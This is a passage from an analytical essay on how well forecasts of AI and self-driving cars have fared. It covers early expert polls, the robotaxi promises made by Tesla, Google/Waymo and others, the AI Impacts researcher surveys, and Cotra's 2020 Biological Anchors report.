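| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
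|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although each is small. The correction doesn't prove that experts are accurate. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected AI soon. The clustering remains, since it didn't depend on the faulty column, but it is clearest among AGI researchers and futurists and absent among the outsiders.

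### Who publishes a date

All these collections include only people who chose to give a date. Someone who expects AI in fifteen years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a century, who will usually write about something else. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of this kind. A chart of dates also leaves out people who thought AI was impossible.

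The 1972 poll gives an idea of how large the effect could be. If its respondents were typical, 27% of the field expected human-level AI within twenty years. If those researchers were five times as likely as the others to publish a date, they would have produced about 65% of the published forecasts.

Grace counts 63 respondents to Michie's question but only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the Singularity Institute's collection, so the real imbalance may have been about that large. Since Armstrong and Sotala reduced any survey to its median, those 63 people would count no more than one enthusiast.

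The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser traced 46 of 65 individual forecasts to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. The collection's compilers had links to the last two. They found only three individual forecasts from the two decades after 1970, all extrapolated from computing power and two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If people in a few social circles habitually said "twenty years", that could easily be mistaken for a general human tendency.

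Later writers selected again by repeating the boldest statements, so a disputed quotation in *Life* became better known than a poll of 67 scientists. Selection can make a cautious profession look reckless, but it doesn't excuse the individual forecasts. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess was thirty years too early, even if many of his colleagues quietly disagreed with it.

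## Self-driving cars

Most of the dates that companies promised for self-driving cars in the 2010s were years too early, even though the companies already had cars that drove themselves. The AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, by contrast, gave dates for machines that nobody knew how to build.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began the modern effort with a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004. Fifteen driverless vehicles set out on a 142-mile course, and the best travelled 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2007, six of eleven teams finished the Urban Challenge, held in a staged city with moving traffic. The winning car, from Carnegie Mellon University, took just over four hours.

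In under four years, the cars had gone from failing in an empty desert to handling traffic, so people naturally expected a product soon. DARPA later wrote that the races had made driverless fleets "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century". That forecast was right, but much vaguer than the dates companies gave.

### The promised dates

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand" the years before "ordinary people can experience this", as quoted in eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. Chea (2012), in *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, reported a different prediction from the same event, that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. A month later, Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its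 robot cars* (2012) reported that Brin was promising robot cars for everyone within five years.

These are three different milestones. Google's project became Waymo, which started giving selected Phoenix residents rides in 2017 with a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020 it let anyone in part of the Phoenix area hail a car with no driver. Brin's forecast was on time if a supervised ride counts, and three years too early if it doesn't. The ten-year version came true in one city, and robot cars for everyone had still not arrived in December 2026.

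Chris Urmson, who led the project's technical work, told the TED conference in March 2015 that his eldest son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" (BBC, *TED 2015*, 2015). This was a goal as much as a forecast. When an interviewer asked how the technology would reach the market, he replied that Google was "still figuring that out" (Google, *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project*, 2015). But that October he also indicated a four-year horizon when asked when people could buy such a car. Fortune (2015) noted that most car executives expected to wait a decade or more. The executives were closer, since Tesla's system, the best known that people can buy, still needed a driver watching the road in late 2026.

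Other companies soon made similar promises. Quartz (2019) collected several, and Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2021) mentions one by General Motors, which owned the self-driving company Cruise.

| Forecast | Date given | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2016: a Tesla drives itself across the United States | end of 2017 | no such drive |
| General Motors, 2018: a Cruise car with no steering wheel is "street-ready" | 2019 | Cruise had postponed its taxi service |
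| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | none |
| Ford, 2017: cars with no pedals or steering wheel, in a defined area | 2021 | none in service |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides are self-driving | 2021 | nearly all still had human drivers |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepted an invitation to help eat the million Tesla robotaxis if they appeared in 2020. He stayed hungry.

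Musk has made unusually many forecasts. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years, and two months later in about two. Every year from 2019 to 2025, he said that Teslas would drive themselves that year or the next. A forecaster's median should move later when a year passes without success, but Musk often presented his dates as close to certain. He said of the 2019 date, "That is not a question mark." Even if he had given each date only a 50% chance, the probability of seven misses in a row would be 1 in 128 if the forecasts were independent. They weren't independent, because they all failed for much the same reason, which was that the cars weren't reliable enough. But someone who had noticed this would no longer have expected success within a year.

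By 2019, expectations for self-driving cars had fallen. Waymo's Phoenix service covered only part of the city and accepted only approved users, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?*. Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, admitted that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles".

### Rare situations

Engineers first find and fix the failures that come up every day. Once a car drives well in ordinary traffic, its remaining failures come from a great many situations that are each very rare. Urmson's examples at TED included a child in a toy car in the street and a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck. Google's cars slowed down and handled both, but nobody could have listed such cases in advance.

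Suppose a car's remaining failures come from 1,000 situations, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. Together they cause a failure every million miles. Fixing one removes a thousandth of the failures, so cutting failures tenfold means fixing 900. Engineers also have to discover the situations. In 2015 Google's cars drove 10,000 miles a week, so they would have met one of the thousand situations about every two years. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and would still take about five years to meet a particular one.

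This example is too pessimistic if a car can learn general lessons. Google relied on machine learning so that its cars could respond to situations they had never encountered. But the lessons have to apply very reliably to new situations, and a good demonstration is weak evidence that they do.

Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years working on self-driving at Tesla, calls the result a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved the first nine. Reaching 99% takes about as much work again, and so does reaching 99.9%. This is an engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measured law, but it turns the date into a threshold calculation:

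years to wait = years per tenfold cut in failures × number of tenfold cuts still needed

Going from one serious failure every 100 miles to one every 100 million miles takes six tenfold cuts in the failure rate. The service is six years away if each cut takes a year, and fifteen years away if each takes two and a half. Forecasters can roughly estimate the starting point from a demonstration, but not how reliable the car must be or how quickly it will improve.

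Musk understood the first part of this. In 2017, he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years, then explained that a car that worked 99.9% of the time would not be good enough.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

A company also needs evidence that its car is safe enough, and deaths are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, worked out how much. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one every 92 million miles. If a self-driving car has a death rate of F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock set F to the human rate and asked how large n must be for this chance to fall to 5%:

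n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives about 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers, because a worse fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of that record. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

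The test is also hard for a safe car to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles. One twice as safe would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Even a car five times as safe would fail 45% of the time. Once deaths do occur, showing that a car's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet.

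Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers. For ordinary crashes, the figure is 1.6 million miles. In 2012 Google was advertising 300,000 accident-free miles, less than a fifth of the distance required for crashes, and its cars had people on board who could take over.

The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the conclusion if that assumption holds and miles without an accident are the only evidence. But companies keep changing the software and adding cities. Under a strict reading of the assumption, each change restarts the count of miles, though it would be unreasonable to treat every update as a new car.

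The mileage requirement did not determine when services opened. Waymo began its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 but did not report on its first million miles with no one at the wheel until February 2023 (Waymo 2023). Most of the evidence on safety came from the service itself. Kalra and Paddock had anticipated this, recommending other kinds of tests and small pilot studies because no company could drive far enough beforehand. Their calculation better explains why a careful company would keep its fleet small at first, when it can't yet know the death rate.

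### Permits and the Cruise accident

California's 2012 law on self-driving cars gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles until January 2015 to write rules, and still required a licensed driver behind the wheel. The state did not allow tests without a driver until 2018. Companies need separate permits to test driverless cars and to offer them to the public, and another agency decides whether they can charge fares.

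Regulation explains little of the delay before 2020, although Musk often added, fairly, that his dates depended on regulators. Arizona's regulators were much more welcoming than California's, and Phoenix's wide, sunny streets are among the easiest in the world to drive on, but Waymo's cars there still had safety drivers in 2019.

Regulation mattered more once the cars worked fairly well. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise halted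 its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

The accident was the kind of rare event that a demonstration would miss. Pulling over after a collision is usually the right thing to do. The accident also ended a service that people had been using for more than a year, so a company that reaches a milestone may not sustain it. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their self-driving company, Argo AI, in October 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal.

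### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo has expanded one city at a time. It usually tests with a specialist in the car, then offers driverless rides to its employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to everyone. In Houston and Dallas, the last step alone took about six months, from February to August 2026. By November, Waymo operated in 15 cities and gave more than half a million rides a week.

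Even this growth was slower than some people expected. Weekly rides had grown fivefold a year, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that Waymo could reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. In the nineteen months after April 2025, weekly rides only roughly doubled.

The safety record is very good. Waymo reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The difference is too large to be chance, but Waymo made the comparison itself, and the human benchmark covers ordinary streets rather than freeways.

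The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At its 2026 pace, Waymo must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July. But that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and a Waymo car was involved in a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the whole distance, too few for a precise comparison. Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October 2026, not enough to prove that they match human drivers even on injuries.

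On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. It then paused all its freeway rides, which it had offered in only five of its operating areas, but its cars kept operating on city streets (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A company with an excellent average record can thus lose permission for one kind of road because of a few unusual situations.

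### When self-driving cars arrived

Someone who wants to score the forecasts has to choose among several reasonable dates.

| What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|
| Cars drive themselves through staged city traffic | 2007 |
| Selected members of the public get rides with a safety driver | 2017, in Phoenix |
| Anyone can hail a car with no driver | 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Anyone can do so in more than ten American cities | by July 2026 |
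| People can sleep in their own car while it drives them anywhere | not by December 2026 |
| Self-driving cars do most of a country's driving | not by December 2026 |

The first and fourth dates are nearly nineteen years apart, and the last milestone may be decades away. Waymo accounts for about 0.01% of the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans travel by car each year. Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends on which milestone is meant, since some passengers already take one to work every morning.

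Urmson's best forecast allowed for this. In March 2016, a year after he talked about his son's driving test, he said that the wait might be three years or thirty and that "honestly, it's a bit of both", depending on where people live. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) granted that a staggered rollout might disappoint some people but considered it a good plan, since faulty software in a car can kill. The forecast has held up well. Phoenix had a driverless service open to the public four and a half years later, while London still had no public Waymo service in late 2026.

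## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Most of the forecasters discussed so far volunteered their predictions, and some had a product to sell. A survey can also reach researchers who would never have published one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who found the error in the Singularity Institute's spreadsheet, has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The people and the questions

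In 2016 Grace's team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported 352 replies, or 21%. In 2022 the team went back to the same two conferences and got 738 replies. For 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, offered each participant $50, and heard from 2,778 people, about 15% of those it reached. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported both of these rounds. (Another team ran a similar survey in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), so its dates aren't directly comparable.)

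The main milestone is *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents in the later rounds were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Each respondent gets one of two question formats. In the *fixed-probability* format, they say in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached. In the *fixed-year* format, they give the probability that it will be reached within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats produce three points on a curve of probability against time.

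The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

Here F₁(t) is the probability the first respondent gives the milestone of happening within t years, and N is the number of respondents. The group's median date is the year in which F reaches 50%. If one person gives an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives 20%, the group's median date is 2040, although neither person's own median is 2040.

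*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The fitted curves come from the gamma distribution, whose curves all eventually reach 100%, so the method treats everyone as believing that the milestone will happen someday. The choice of curve also matters a lot for distant dates. Suppose two people both give a 30% chance within 50 years, and neither gives a probability for any later date. One gives 7% within 10 years and 13% within 20, and the other gives 2% and 7%. The fitted curves put the first person's median about 97 years away and the second person's about 76. The person who is more sceptical about the next two decades gets the earlier date because that person's probability is rising faster by year 50.

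### Two dates for nearly the same event

Some respondents got a question about *full automation of labor* instead of one about every task. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: 10% likely by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
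| Every occupation: 10% likely by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50% likely by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The text of the later paper gives 2136 for the last figure in the 2016 column. That looks like a slip, since the original result was 122 years from 2016.)

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years. That is slightly less than the 50 years forecast in the 1972 poll, but more than twice the 20 years that published forecasters often gave. This supports the suspicion that people who publish dates expect AI sooner than their colleagues do.

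The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation is much harder to explain. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put full automation 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

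Grace and colleagues don't know why the question about occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks. They point out that people who got the occupations question were first asked when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest job to automate could easily push the date back. Respondents in 2023 also expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated after high-level machine intelligence arrived, even though its definition covers every task, including surgery.

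Alexander compares this with a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. People with firm views would have answered both wordings the same way, but people without a settled opinion made one up on the spot, and the wording influenced it. Most AI researchers seem to lack a settled opinion about dates. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had previously thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

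### A date that depends on the format

The fixed-probability format (in what year will the chance reach 50%?) and the fixed-year format (what is the chance within ten years?) should give consistent answers, since they ask about points on the same curve. But in 2023, answers in the fixed-probability format put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and answers in the fixed-year format put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines estimates of about 2040 and about 2057. In 2016, too, respondents given the fixed-probability format gave waits about 29% shorter, after adjusting for region, seniority and other differences. One possible reason is that people asked to name a year choose one they can imagine, while people asked for the chance within ten years can just write a small number.

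Forecasts varied even more with where respondents had studied. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the forecasts came from technical knowledge, one would expect the most experienced researchers to differ from the newest, and it's hard to see why the region of a first degree should change the date by decades.

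The respondents may still be right that powerful AI is decades rather than centuries away, or that it has become more likely. But a reader can't use a survey to decide whether to plan for 2040 or 2057 if the answer depends on the question format.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for full automation shifted earlier by 48 years. In the previous six years, their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved by only one year, although AI had also improved a great deal in that period.

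Sampling error doesn't explain the shift, because the typical answer among respondents given the fixed-probability format fell by about 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The four added publications can't explain it either, because researchers who published in them gave dates for high-level machine intelligence that differed from the others' by about three months.

The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The respondents were right to react to it, but a shift of thirteen years in fourteen months suggests that many of them hadn't worked out beforehand what they expected to see on the way to powerful AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, explained similar jumps more charitably in a remark that Alexander quotes. He said that splashy events lead people to think the question through again, and that some of the change comes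 from the thinking rather than the event.

Dates for narrower tasks moved much less. The average date for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved one year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Many of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the 13-year shift in the headline date is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two formats in 2023.

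### Poker, laundry and school essays

The surveys' dates for narrower tasks are easier to score. In 2016 Grace's team asked about 32 such tasks, and in 2023 Alexander, with the help of three judges, checked which ones AI had achieved. He admits that some of the verdicts are debatable.

The table gives two versions of the 2016 forecast. The "combined" date comes from the team's published method, which averages the curves from both formats. The other 2016 date and the 2022 date are the median answers that Alexander used.

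| Task | 2016, combined | 2016, median answer | 2022, median answer | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
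| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | mid-2021 | 2027 | not by June 2023 |

Alexander was amazed by the 2016 answers. By his count, the respondents predicted six tasks too early and six too late, though his table seems to list eight that were too early. Only one outcome fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. They had been 90% sure that AI would have mastered the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

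The score is a little less impressive with the combined dates. The forecast for the school essay, which Alexander calls exactly right, becomes three years too late. AI had achieved six of the tasks in the table, each one to four years before its combined date, while Angry Birds and laundry were overdue. The 2016 respondents were somewhat too pessimistic about language and code, and too optimistic about some games and robots. This is still a good result for forecasts made before any chatbot could write a decent paragraph, and far better than Simon's forecast of ten years for chess.

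The 2022 respondents did much worse. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents' median date for that milestone was 2027. They also gave 2025 for writing simple Python code and sorting unfamiliar images into groups, both of which AI had done in 2021. Grace had kept the old tasks so that the two surveys would match.

ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the judges decided that it met five further milestones. The median forecasts for these had been four, five, five, nine and ten years. Respondents may have given future dates for the finished tasks because they assumed that the questions meant something harder, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for these five, which nobody had achieved when they answered. By June 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks, eight of them so early that respondents had put the chance of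 AI achieving them by then below 10%.

Alexander's explanation is *Platt's law*, named after the writer Charles Platt, which is the claim that forecasters always put powerful AI about thirty years away. He suggests that people choose a wait that sounds right for a task's difficulty: about three years if it seems easy, five to ten if moderately hard, and fifty if very hard. This habit produced good dates in 2016, when the moderately hard tasks happened to be about six years away, but bad ones by 2022, when the same tasks were months away or finished.

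Between 2016 and 2022, the median change in respondents' predicted dates was three years later. This is halfway between no change, which we would expect if they had been predicting a fixed year, and six years, which we would expect if they had been repeating the same wait. The 2016 answers therefore probably owed something to knowledge and something to luck, and we can't distinguish the two from a single round of accurate dates.

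### In defence of the surveys

Grace answers most complaints about the sample well in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She explains that the invitations described the topic vaguely, that about 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that a comparable survey by another team had a response rate of only 4%. Her team also looked up hundreds of researchers who hadn't replied. Some groups, such as people working in industry, were underrepresented, but not by enough to explain errors of decades. The respondents seem to be a fair sample of the field, so other researchers in it probably share their mistakes.

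She lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as a weakness of the surveys and recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. She defends using them because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. This is a reasonable argument for surveying researchers, but it doesn't justify quoting 2047.

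Averaging can make a group more accurate than its members because individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares. If a question format or a habit of thought pushes most people's answers in the same direction, averaging 2,778 answers instead of 352 will narrow the confidence interval without reducing that shared error.

The headline dates also omit the respondents' ranges. The 2016 ranges were wide enough to avoid all but one bad miss, but the 2022 ranges were too narrow or too late to help much.

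Respondents also got the order of the tasks partly right. In 2016 they put five tasks more than 15 years away: proving publishable theorems, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, writing a bestseller, learning Go from no more games than a human champion has played, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text. By June 2023, AI had achieved none of these five, but about ten of the other 27. Respondents ordered the easier tasks poorly. In 2022, the correlation between how soon they expected a task and whether AI achieved it was only 0.1 to 0.2, and they again expected Angry Birds first.

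### A Millennium Prize problem by 2054

Mathematics did not follow this order. In 2023 Grace's team added a task in which an AI must solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, without further human input. The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is thirty years after the survey, as Platt's law would predict.

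AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. The wait was 21 months, and the median forecast date was about 28 years too late.

The forecast still looks wrong even if a strict judge excludes the Riemann hypothesis because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and the task allows no further human input. The task requires only a long-standing problem, not a Millennium Prize problem, and it is very unlikely that all of the hundreds of solutions needed human help.

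A median date of 2054 leaves some room for an earlier success. Someone whose median was thirty years away and who thought the chance was the same every year would have given success in the first 21 months a probability of about 4%. Although one such miss could be bad luck, after the eight early arrivals in the 2022 survey it looks more like researchers habitually underestimated how quickly AI was improving at intellectual work.

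Researchers had taken some notice of progress in mathematics. Their median forecast for the Putnam competition moved from 2051 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, and for routinely proving publishable theorems it moved from 2066 to 2037. In July 2024, five months before the last survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But competition problems have known answers, and many people thought that open problems would need something different. Solving a famous open problem seemed so remote that in 2023 respondents expected it to happen even later than machines doing every task better than people. These forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since human workers hadn't solved those problems either.

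People who followed AI forecasting closely also expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the median panel member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

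The survey supports Armstrong and Sotala's point that it is hard to predict when an insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, will come. But AI solved so many open problems within a few months that the insights now seem to have come from the general improvement of the models rather than from separate strokes of luck. Forecasters could try to measure that improvement.

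## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

Computing power was the obvious thing to measure because it had grown fairly smoothly for decades. To get a date for AI from that trend, forecasters also needed a threshold. The human brain is the only proven general intelligence, so several people estimated how much computing a brain does and when machines would do as much.

### When computers match the brain

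The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Starting from the retina, whose calculations scientists understood better than the rest of the brain's, he estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion (10^13) operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, around 2010.

Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec's hardware forecast, made two decades earlier, was only two years off, but AI in 2010 was nowhere near human level. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, a much higher figure than Moravec's, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. None came close by then. Supercomputers had passed Kurzweil's figure about ten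 years earlier, again without human-level AI. Yudkowsky had made the same kind of mistake as a teenager in 1999, when he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability.

A computer as fast as a brain is no use to someone who doesn't know how to program it. Today's AI gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a model over a huge number of examples. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model for a second, so a forecaster who uses hardware to predict when transformative AI will arrive has to estimate how much computation the training will take.

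### How much computation training might take

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, as Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). That September, Cotra shared her report of more than 200 pages, usually called Bio Anchors, in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

Cotra answered the narrower question of when an AI project could afford the computation to train a transformative model. She counted a model as transformative if it would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30% a year, once people used it wherever it was profitable. She measured computation in *FLOP*, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

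Her main estimate had four steps:

1. A brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP a second. Cotra raised this to 10^16, on the guess that the software of 2020 was less efficient than a brain.
2. A neural network doing that much work each second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11.
3. Experiments on smaller networks suggested that one of this size would need about 10^13 training examples.
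4. Each example requires some amount of experience, H, measured in seconds.

Multiplying these together gives

training computation ≈ 10^16 × 10^13 × H = 10^29 × H FLOP

Cotra worked with probability distributions instead of single values, and hers centred on a figure about ten times higher.

H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but may be years for one learning to run a research project. Cotra considered H her largest uncertainty, so she split the estimate into three anchors, with horizons of up to 17 minutes, 12 days and 32 years.

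Cotra added three anchors based on other biological quantities. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. The genome anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained over a long horizon. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

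The table gives each anchor's central estimate with 2020 algorithms, as the research group Epoch AI reports it, and the weight Cotra gave that anchor.

| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
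| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

(Epoch AI reverses the weights for the short and long horizons.) Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Added up from the top, the weights reach the halfway point within the medium horizon, between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3.

### From computation to a date

Cotra then forecast how quickly AI companies would close that gap. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. For most anchors, she assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance would also halve every two to three years, a decline called *algorithmic progress*.

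Cotra's probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a company could afford the computation needed to train it by then. It came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought a reasonable person's median could be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040.

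Cotra's date can't be scored before 2050. Alexander's post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), treats it as about twenty years too late because most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But that compares her forecast with other forecasts, which are for a slightly different milestone. Checking her assumptions about the years since 2020 is a better test, because people have since measured most of those quantities.

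### What the report got right

In 2020 many researchers doubted that bigger training runs would keep producing better AI. Cotra built her forecast on the assumption that they would, and they did. Alexander also credits her with more or less predicting the boom in data centres.

Her spending forecast looks particularly good beside others from the time. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, according to outside estimates. Cotra's $1 billion was 2.5 times too high, while the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was about eleven times too low.

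### The growth of effective compute

A model's *effective compute* is the computation used to train it multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A model with ten times the effective compute of GPT-3 may have been trained on ten times as many chips, or on the same chips with algorithms ten times as efficient.

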